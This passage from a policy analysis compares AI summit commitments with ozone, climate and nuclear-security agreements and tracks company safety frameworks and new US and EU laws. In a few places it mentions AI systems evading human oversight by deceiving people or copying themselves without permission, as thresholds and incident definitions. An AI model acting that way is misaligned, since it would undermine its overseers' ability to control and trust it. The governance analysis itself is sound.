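Climate negotiators copied the ozone method, starting with a general convention and leaving limits for later. In 1992 European governments wanted to bind rich countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States refused, and the UN climate convention included the target only as an aim. Crossen (2003) explained in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* that the convention merely encouraged its members to stabilise emissions.

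For some years, the climate talks seemed to follow the same sequence as those on ozone. At their first annual conference, in 1995, the climate convention's members decided that their commitments were inadequate. In 1997 they agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for industialised countries that added up to an emissions cut of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Crossen noted that as soon as governments had real targets, they wanted assurance that others would meet theirs.

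To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55 members, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions. By June 2003 it had 110 members, but they covered only 43.9% of those emissions. Because the United States had refused to join, the protocol could not reach 55% without Russia, whose ratification brought it into force in 2005.

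A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. It could avoid this penalty by leaving, as Canada did in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. China and India had no targets. The protocol required more than the convention did, but its limits covered a shrinking share of global emissions. It also lacked trade measures like those that had kept countries in the ozone agreement.

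Governments tried to replace the Kyoto Protocol with a treaty for all major emitters at Copenhagen in 2009. They had given themselves two years to prepare, but officials left too many disputes for the more than one hundred leaders who attended to settle. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord in the final hours. A few countries objected to its contents and to the way this small group had drafted it, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. The accord asked each country to write its own pledge.

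That improvised arrangement became the basis of the Paris Agreement of 2015, which legally requires members to submit a pledge every five years but not to achieve it. Each pledge should go further than the last. It is hard to say whether Copenhagen delayed progress by six years or made Paris possible by showing that the United States and China would not accept a treaty with imposed targets. Either way, the modest system came after the ambitious one, while advocates of small steps expect the reverse.

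### The record of the Paris pledges

Only 15 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement submitted new pledges by the deadline of 10 February 2025, according to IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* (2025). Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 and calculated that the countries that missed the deadline produced 83% of global emissions. Most of them eventually submitted pledges. Later figures come from UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) and UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey.

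| Date | Parties that had submitted a new pledge |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 or 15 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 27 March 2026 | more than 130 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

So a duty with no penalty led about 85% of governments to produce a document, though most were more than seven months late. The agreement's members expected each round of pledges to be stronger, but IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) found no faster yearly cuts than in the previous round. If governments kept the new pledges in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below their 2025 level, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment. Keeping peak temperature as low as is still possible would require a 45% cut. A separate UN study, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges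 would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, found that the pledges would cut emissions by 6% from 2019 levels, about a tenth of what scientists consider necessary to hold warming to 1.5°C.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now expects warming of about 2.6°C this century if governments keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The figure for current policies is unchanged from the year before, but the figure for pledges has risen from the 2.3–2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). In that report, UNEP warned that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C. The United States has since left the agreement for the second time.

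Defenders of the Paris system compare these numbers with the situation before 2015. The Antalya draft said that "some projections" had then pointed to more than 4°C of warming. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, a real improvement that happened under the weaker of the two systems.

Cheap renewable energy could explain much of the slower growth in emissions. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). German subsidies and Chinese factories that predated the Paris Agreement caused much of the fall in solar panel prices. UNEP also found evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and some governments may have adopted or kept such policies because of their pledges. But even with cheaper technology,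 emissions fell in only 63 countries over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while they rose by 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others. The Paris Agreement probably contributed to the slower growth, but nobody can say convincingly how much.

### A weak text that its critics refused

At the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, governments that wanted a stronger agreement rejected a modest one, which is rare. The conference was the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall political decision. More than 130 parties, including the EU, Britain and many small island states, refused a draft that did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia had blocked any such wording.

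Chatterjee and Kung (2026) gave a different account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries. They blamed the EU for threatening to walk out and said many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weaknesses, particularly on money. Both accounts come from organisations with a side in the dispute. They may be partly compatible, since a country can want stronger language on fossil fuels and still prefer a weak text to none.

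The refusal did less damage than it might have. Governments still adopted many separate decisions, and about 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Several unfinished items go automatically onto the next conference's agenda. An AI summit host has no such agenda, so a failed text could leave less behind. It is too early to tell whether the governments that refused will get stronger wording next time or the oil exporters will block it again.

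### Nuclear security

The closest precedent for the AI summits is the four Nuclear Security Summits held between 2010 and 2016. President Obama started them to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Leaders from 47 countries came to Washington for the first summit, and later ones took place in Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. The summits' joint statements were not legally binding.

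The organisers went further than most declarations do by encouraging each government to bring a specific national pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift", and report on it at the next summit. From 2012, groups of willing countries also made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets", which did not need everyone's consent. In one 2014 basket, 35 countries promised to build international guidelines on nuclear security into their own rules and to accept outside reviews. China and India joined later.

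The American government counted more than 260 national pledges at the first three nuclear security summits and reported in March 2016 that countries had carried out nearly three quarters of them. That figure warrants some caution because governments mostly reported on their own pledges, and some pledges were vague or easy to meet. Others were substantial, such as Ukraine's promise in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, the last of which left the country shortly before the 2012 Seoul summit. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016.

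The nuclear security summits also helped bring a binding agreement into force. In 2005 governments had agreed on an amendment extending the treaty on protecting nuclear material from international transport to domestic use and storage. It needed ratification by two thirds of the treaty's members, and progress was slow. At every summit, leaders urged one another to ratify it, and it took effect in May 2016, weeks after the last summit. This is a fairly good example of momentum, although the summits only had to speed up approval of a stricter text that already existed.

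The nuclear security summits did not produce a stricter agreement of their own. Some former officials and experts wanted a new convention with common security standards, but the idea gained little support from governments. More than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable material was in military programmes, which the summits hardly addressed. There is little sign that the summits' pledges prevented a convention, since the nuclear powers had shown no interest in letting others examine their military stocks.

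Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit as its relations with Washington worsened, and the series ended with Obama's presidency. The leaders left plans for five existing international bodies to carry on the work, and officials from some of the countries continued to meet. The International Atomic Energy Agency has held ministerial conferences, but these include many more countries, and in 2024 the ministers failed to agree on a joint declaration. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell to 22 by 2018 and was the same in 2023. By then the Nuclear Threat Initiative was reporting that security conditions had begun to worsen in some respects.

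Several countries finished removing their uranium just before a nuclear security summit, and a fixed date with other leaders watching probably made them hurry. Losing that pressure may be only part of the reason progress stopped after 2016. The United States had been removing uranium from research reactors abroad for years before the first summit, so some governments may have been presenting work that was already under way. Governments also dealt with the easiest stocks first. Both factors would have slowed the removals after 2016 even if the summits had continued.

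### Famous cases and the wider record

People know about the ozone agreement because it succeeded and about the Copenhagen climate summit because it failed in front of the world's leaders. Many modest agreements that led nowhere attracted little attention. Suppose that 10 out of 100 modest agreements led to a strict one. If historians write about 5 of those successes and 5 of the 90 failures, half of the cases they cover will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten.

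A less famous case is the World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003. Its members added a protocol on smuggled tobacco in 2012, which took effect in 2018. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* presents this as an advantage of starting with a framework. It also lists two drawbacks of treaties: negotiations may fail or produce something unworkable, and treaties are expensive while their benefits come much later. Unlike the Vienna Convention, the tobacco convention contained real duties from the start.

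A better way to avoid this bias is to collect all the studies that measure what treaties did. Hoffman and colleagues published the first such review in 2022. They found 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarised the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effects overall.

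The review then compared ways of making governments comply, leaving out the trade and finance treaties. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to do worse, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may be because more countries had to agree on the text. They concluded that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

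Supporters of modest commitments at AI summits often hope that reporting and openness will be enough. The review gives them little support, but it gives no more support to ambitious agreements that lack penalties. Its finding on enforcement also fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that deep agreements need enforcement.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard as normal, and that this may matter more than the later legal steps. If they are right, a summit without a binding result could still influence behaviour. However, governments may sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the signing would not have caused the change.

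The review can't settle the question for AI. It converted different kinds of results to a common statistical scale that reflects both the size and the certainty of an effect, so a small effect with plenty of data can look impressive. Governments may also put penalties mainly into treaties they already intend to keep. Most experts think the Montreal Protocol is very effective, but an average for environmental treaties can hide one such treaty among many weak ones. The review also didn't compare treaties with voluntary commitments, so it provides no evidence that a summit would do better to avoid treaties.

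### Conditions for a stricter agreement

Countries strengthened the ozone agreement quickly. They strengthened the test ban slowly, and only after the Cold War rivalry behind the tests had ended. The climate agreements became stricter and then looser. The nuclear security pledges led to useful work, but no stricter agreement followed. Several conditions could explain these differences.

| Condition | Nuclear tests | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear security |
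|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence made the danger more pressing | At first, until fallout declined | Yes, within months of the first step | Yes, but gradually | No major attack or theft |
| Those who had to change could do so cheaply | Only after the Cold War | Yes, once companies developed substitutes | Not at first, more so recently | Yes for research reactors, no for military stocks |
| Staying out was costly | No | Yes, because of trade measures | No | No |
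| The United States pressed for more | At times | Yes | At times | Yes, until 2016 |
| Governments had set a date for the next step | No, until 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2016 |

Four cases are too few to show how much each of the five conditions contributed. The table does suggest that a date for the next step is not enough on its own, because the climate talks have always had one. A date helped on ozone, where companies and the leading governments also had reasons to go further.

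AI partly resembles ozone on the first condition, because the incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 gave governments something concrete to discuss. But the Antarctic measurements showed the feared damage already happening on a vast scale, while the AI incidents show only that systems can behave in ways their developers did not intend. People can still disagree about whether a future system could cause a catastrophe.

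How much companies and governments would have to give up depends on what an agreement requires. A developer that must test its models and report accidents can still sell them, and may want the same rules for its competitors, as American makers of CFCs did. A halt to training more capable models is closer to a ban on nuclear tests during the Cold War, because the companies and governments involved see the next model as a source of power over their rivals and have no equally valuable substitute.

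Penalizing countries that stay out should be easier for AI than for climate, because governments could withhold advanced chips from them, as Belfield proposed. But that threat would work badly against the United States, which controls much of the supply together with its allies. The American government wanted stricter ozone rules and its largest producer came to support them, so the trade measures only had to bring in more reluctant countries. Supporters of an ambitious AI agreement would need to change the position of the United States, the country best able to impose such measures.

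## Checking what the AI summit commitments led to

The treaties on nuclear tests and ozone had decades to produce results, while the AI summits have had three years. That is too little time to rule out a late success, but enough to check whether governments and companies kept their promises and whether anyone has turned them into something stricter.

### Five questions for each commitment

Supporters and critics of summits both tend to check the commitments that suit their view. Asking the same five questions about every commitment makes it harder to be selective.

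1. Who promised what, and by when? Read the agreed text, because press releases tend to improve on it. After Seoul, the UK government announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' text contained only a plan to help identify them and a hope of having proposals ready for Paris.
2. Did they do it? The evidence should come from somebody other than the party that made the promise. A published document proves only that a company wrote it.
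3. Would they have done it anyway? Look at what was already under way on the day of signing, and at what similar companies or governments did without signing.
4. What did others build on it? Look for laws, budgets and later texts that reuse its content, and for drafters who explain where they got their ideas.
5. What fell away? Compare each summit's texts with those of the summit before, since governments rarely announce that they have given something up.

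The third question is the hardest, and the answer is often a range. It helps to ask all five questions at the deadline and again a year or two later, because a company can keep a promise on time and retreat from it afterwards.

Nobody in the summit series is responsible for checking what the commitments led to. Velasco and colleagues proposed meetings between summits, partly to track earlier promises. Before the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* urged the organisers to review existing commitments as well as announce new ones. No host appears to have published a systematic review, so non-profits and academics have done most of the checking.

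### The Bletchley Declaration and its scientific report

There is little to check in the Bletchley Declaration itself, beyond the planned second meeting, which took place in Seoul.

The scientific report is easier to judge, and few other summit promises have met their deadlines as well. Yoshua Bengio led the work, and the interim version appeared in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before New Delhi.

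Without the Bletchley summit, someone else would probably have produced a similar report, but later. A UN advisory body was already at work in late 2023 and went on to recommend an international scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly did not appoint the panel's members until February 2026, so the summit probably gave governments a joint survey about two years sooner.

It is harder to show what governments did with the report. The Seoul leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But it is difficult to name a law that any government attributes to the report. The United States backed the first full edition but reportedly declined to back the second, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped shared evidence would gradually bring reluctant governments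 closer together. Officials may still have read and used a report that their government would not endorse.

### The testing institutes and their new names

Velasco and colleagues count the British and American AI safety institutes among the summits' early achievements. Both governments announced their institutes around the time of Bletchley, and the summit gave them a reason to hurry. But the British one grew out of a taskforce the government had created months earlier, so it would probably have existed in some form without a summit.

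At Bletchley, leading developers supported a plan for governments to test new models before release, but they were slow to cooperate at first. In April 2024, journalists reported that three of the four developers they had asked about had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

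The Seoul leaders' "shared ambition" to link the institutes became a network in November 2024, when representatives of nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco. Members have since run several joint tests, including one in ten languages. Although the Seoul text was not binding, the network would probably not have formed so soon without it.

The institutes and their network then changed their names. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security instead of issues such as bias. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new instructions included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,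 Evaluation and Science.

A new name does not necessarily mean less work on dangerous models, and "security" covers some of the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. The British institute kept its technical staff and continued to study loss of control. The American change matters more for a future agreement because supporters of modest commitments expect an institute to develop expertise and then argue for stronger rules, and the American institute now has orders to resist some of them. The Seoul text also mentioned monitoring harms and accidents, but there is little public evidence that the network does this.

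In Britain, summit commitments may have substituted for domestic regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the country set up its institute and hosted the first summit but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not by the time the paper was written. The institute may have made a law seem less urgent, but there is better evidence for the explanation in press reports at the time, that ministers delayed because they did not want to fall out with Washington.

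### Did companies publish their safety frameworks?

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks is the easiest summit commitment to check. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, compared what each of the 16 original signatories had published with what the text required. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the group found six companies had fully met the commitments at the deadline of 10 February 2025, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

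Even among the six, The Midas Project (2025) gave no company a grade above B-, which went to Anthropic, and it found the risk thresholds vague in every framework. The grades are one organisation's opinion of the frameworks and are weak evidence of whether companies followed them.

The deadline seems to have had most of its effect before it passed. By then, 20 companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments, according to a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 10 of the original 16 have published a framework, the same number that had fully or partly complied in February 2025. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

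Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed safety policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Counting only the other companies' policies gives a rough upper limit on what the Seoul commitment achieved.

| Companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments | Number | Have published a framework |
|---|---|---|
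| Had a detailed policy before Seoul | 3 | 3 |
| Other original signatories | 13 | 7 |
| Joined later | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Seoul, then, prompted at most nine frameworks, or arguably ten, since Google DeepMind published its policy only four days before the summit and may have had the meeting in mind. The true figure could be lower, because companies that sell in Europe knew that the EU would soon require something similar, and some of them might have copied Anthropic and OpenAI anyway.

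Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives only weak evidence of what signing achieved. Of nine leading developers assessed in July 2026, five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had. But both non-signatories are Chinese and answer to a different set of rules, and Z.ai, which is also Chinese, signed but has not published one. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of signing from that of nationality, or to support a precise estimate, but promising a specific document by a set date probably did produce several documents that would not otherwise have existed by February 2025.

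### Promises to the White House

The fullest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers eight earlier commitments, which the Biden administration collected from 16 companies between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 specific points, such as whether a company tests its models for weaknesses or offers rewards to outsiders who find them. It gives each company one mark for every point on which the company had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

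The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, though most of the promises did not require disclosure. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, so the 17% could reflect secrecy as well as neglect. Some companies also built few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they don't know what the companies would have done without the promises. The safest conclusion is that outsiders could confirm only about half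 of the promises a year and a half after the first ones were made.

The wording of the commitments made it harder to check what they led to. The first version covered only models more powerful than anything then available, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best without having to apply the commitments to it. The version for later signatories covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Both versions were meant to last until regulation on the same issues took effect, so the White House presented the commitments as an interim measure.

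### The frameworks that became weaker

A company that published a framework by the deadline could still weaken it later. In the newest broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For their safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Reviewers complained that the frameworks' thresholds were rarely numerical and that few companies let anyone outside management stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can overrule its safety advisory group.

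The more serious finding is that four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its commitment with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google had already warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

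Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release model weights openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they matter less for the weakened pledges, which anyone can confirm by comparing the old and new frameworks.

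These changes may not have broken the Seoul commitments. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the promise to stop has no exception for competition, but another clause lets companies change their approach without limit. A company can therefore publish a framework, remove the most demanding part and still comply with the letter of what it signed.

The pattern fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that deeper agreements need more enforcement. Writing a framework costs a large company very little, and most large companies wrote one. A company that stopped work on a leading model could lose billions of dollars and its place in the market, and the companies loosened their promise to stop. Their reason, which supporters of ambitious agreements would recognise, is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

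In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on other well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could check. None of them specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Their requests for rules that bind everyone are one sign of momentum, but such requests are also convenient to make while no government is offering those rules.

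### From voluntary frameworks to law

The best evidence for a momentum effect is that safety frameworks have become a legal matter in Europe and parts of the United States. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. All three require a document much like the one the companies promised in Seoul.

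The EU code is voluntary, but the duties to assess and reduce severe risks are in the EU's AI Act, and a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, although it had accepted the Seoul commitments fourteen months earlier. Accepting a weaker commitment therefore doesn't show that a company will accept a stronger one.

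| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it | Give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary if needed | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Must hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes, by the company's own thresholds | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No | No |
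| Time limit for reporting serious incidents | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Takes effect | May 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

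The American laws made the commitment to write and publish legally binding but left out the promise to stop. New York's legislature had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The laws also went further on information sharing than the Seoul commitments, in which companies had only agreed to "work toward" it.

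Incident reporting shows how much difference a legal duty can make. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic wrote its procedure for notifying the authorities to comply with the deadlines in California and the EU. Google DeepMind says only, in its voluntary framework, that it will "aim" to share information if a model poses a serious and unresolved risk to the public. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although by then California law required it to report critical incidents.

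### Did the summits cause these laws?

Work on two of the three laws began before the Seoul commitments, although the laws followed the commitments by a year or so, as they would if the commitments had created momentum. EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, including safety duties for the most capable models and a plan for a code of practice. Governments gave the act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the sixteen companies announced their commitments. In California, a bill introduced in February 2024 would have required developers to write safety protocols and exposed them to heavier liability than SB 53 does, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

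The laws and the Seoul commitments also both built on frameworks that AI companies had already begun publishing. The first appeared in September 2023, according to the updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to SB 53's opening findings, major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported enough. This is good evidence that voluntary action helped to produce a law. It supports crediting the companies' early policies at least as much as the summit, because a legislator could have found three of them without Seoul. Still, having a dozen made it easier to argue that the requirement was reasonable and that companies could meet it.

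Velasco and colleagues claim that the EU code built on commitments from the summits. Two of them, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were in a good position to know because they helped lead the drafting of the code. But the memo appeared before the code was finished, and its authors had an interest in showing that summits work. Bengio and Anderljung's involvement does show one way a summit can influence a law, through experts who work on both. California had a similar connection. After the veto, the governor asked a small group of experts for advice, and one of its leaders, Cuéllar, had praised Bletchley as a diplomatic breakthrough.

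New York's law draws more on California's than on any summit. The two laws define a critical safety incident by the same four events, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois law alongside them. Once one state has a workable text, other states can copy it without an international meeting.

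The EU and California would probably have regulated frontier developers at about the same time without the Seoul commitments. The commitments did add momentum, but less than the dates suggest. They seem to have influenced the form of the rules more than their existence, by making the company framework the obvious document to ask for.

Legal duties may also have changed the frameworks. A company that must comply with its own published framework has a reason to remove any commitment it might not want to keep. As the American and European deadlines approached, developers published fuller frameworks but weakened their pledges to pause. The companies that gave a reason cited competitors, not legal risk, so the connection to legal duties is unproven. Still, this incentive is a predictable weakness in a law that enforces whatever a company chooses to write.

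There is less evidence than critics might expect that companies used their promises to block legislation. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed in Seoul, opposed California's first bill in 2024. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should make such rules, and did not rely on its Seoul promise to argue that a law was unnecessary.

### The thresholds that never arrived

The ministers at Seoul wanted thresholds for severe risks. Their text named models that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

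No joint proposal appears to have come out before the Paris summit, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The OECD held a public consultation on thresholds in the summer of 2024, and several academic groups published suggestions, but governments did not turn this work into a common position or set a new date.

France and India had both signed the ministers' text. They co-chaired the Paris summit, and India hosted the next one, so either could have put the thresholds back on the agenda. Nobody had been assigned in the undertaking to write a first draft of the thresholds, and no government had to explain why no draft existed.

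This is the most plausible case of substitution in the series. The day before the ministers met, sixteen companies had promised to set their own thresholds by the same deadline. A busy official could easily have concluded that the subject was already being dealt with. If so, the substitute was a poor one, because the companies' thresholds were vague in February 2025 and rarely numerical in 2026.

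Several other explanations seem stronger. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, so two of the countries most interested in the work had new leaders before the deadline. The French hosts wanted a broader summit. The task was also difficult, and the ministers had acknowledged a need for more data on some of the risks. No minister is on record as saying that the companies' promises made the work unnecessary, and neglect explains the outcome at least as well as the idea that those promises replaced the work.

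The failure to agree on a threshold still had consequences. California's law defines a catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It leaves each developer to decide which abilities would make a model that dangerous. If 27 countries and the EU had agreed on a threshold, legislators could have used that instead.

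### The New Delhi promises

The companies' promises in New Delhi are too recent to judge fully. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. Their usage data are due by the next summit, in June 2027. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, they should also report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began in the G7. The text is easier to check than many others because it includes a deadline and reporting channels.

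The promise on usage data, however, required little new from the largest companies. Anthropic had been publishing regular reports on how people use its models at work since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT conversations in September of that year. The commitment will change more if it leads companies that have published nothing to release usage data, or if the companies agree to measure usage in comparable ways. For example, a government that wants to know whether AI is replacing translators can do little with three datasets that each classify jobs differently.

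The promise on multilingual testing is looser. It allows "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), so almost any new test in an Indian or African language would fulfil it. Such tests can still matter for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The testing institutes' network had begun to study this before the New Delhi summit.

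By December 2026 there was no clear sign that these promises were leading to the binding agreements Stuart Russell had hoped for. A fair check in Geneva would list every signatory and what each had published, excluding anything they were already publishing in February 2026.

### From safety to investment

The summits' agenda began to widen just six months after Bletchley, when the Seoul leaders declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "inter-related goals" and included all three in the programme. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Fortune (2026)'s headline on the New Delhi summit paired the declaration with "a $200 billion boost". DGA Group observed that safety was not a core theme there. The summit's official website, run by IndiaAI, lists more than ten outcome documents, on subjects including science, climate and child safety.

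There is little evidence that politicians moved on from safety because they felt Bletchley and Seoul had dealt with it, though critics could argue this. Vice-President Vance told the Paris audience that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety. He was rejecting the earlier agenda, not treating it as complete. The hosts also had their own reasons to shift the focus. France and India both wanted investment, and most of the countries they invited have no frontier developer to regulate but do have schools, farms and hospitals that could use AI.

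The agenda may have had to widen for the summits to grow. Twenty-eight countries could discuss the most capable models for two days, but ninety probably would not have come for that. Organizers face the same choice between depth and participation when they set the agenda as when they draft the text. Work on severe risks continued, but more of it moved to places where fewer governments had to agree, such as Brussels and Sacramento.

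AI developers have also kept making voluntary promises outside the summits. At the White House in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. In December, several developers accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made at least five sets of voluntary promises since July 2023, counting those in Seoul and New Delhi.

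The White House accord could be the clearest test yet of whether voluntary commitments lead to binding rules or take their place. Its independent audits go further than the Seoul text, which asked companies only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. By the time delegates reach Geneva, it should be clear whether any auditor has published a report, and whether the administration is using the accord as a draft for a law or as an argument against one.

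## Drafting a modest commitment so that it can be tightened

In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a specific document by a specific date, and most of them published one. The ministers who met there a day later only hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready in time, and no thresholds followed. Both commitments were voluntary, so the drafting probably explains part of the difference.

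A modest commitment is easier to strengthen later if it specifies who will do what and by when, requires evidence that outsiders can see, includes a review clause and a condition that triggers stronger duties, and assigns a body to track it between summits. Each of these features can reduce the number of signatories, some far more than others.

### What each part costs

Suppose governments and companies have agreed that there should be more reporting of serious AI incidents, and a drafter wants to turn this into a commitment that a later summit could tighten.

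The sentence doesn't yet say who reports. Writing "each developer" may deter a developer that would have signed a collective promise. But if nobody is assigned to report, each party can wait for the others. Before the Paris summit of 2025, the Brussels think tank CFG proposed that the countries attending take joint first steps towards international risk thresholds, as the Seoul ministers had hoped. Governments therefore had a starting point, but no official was responsible for acting on it.

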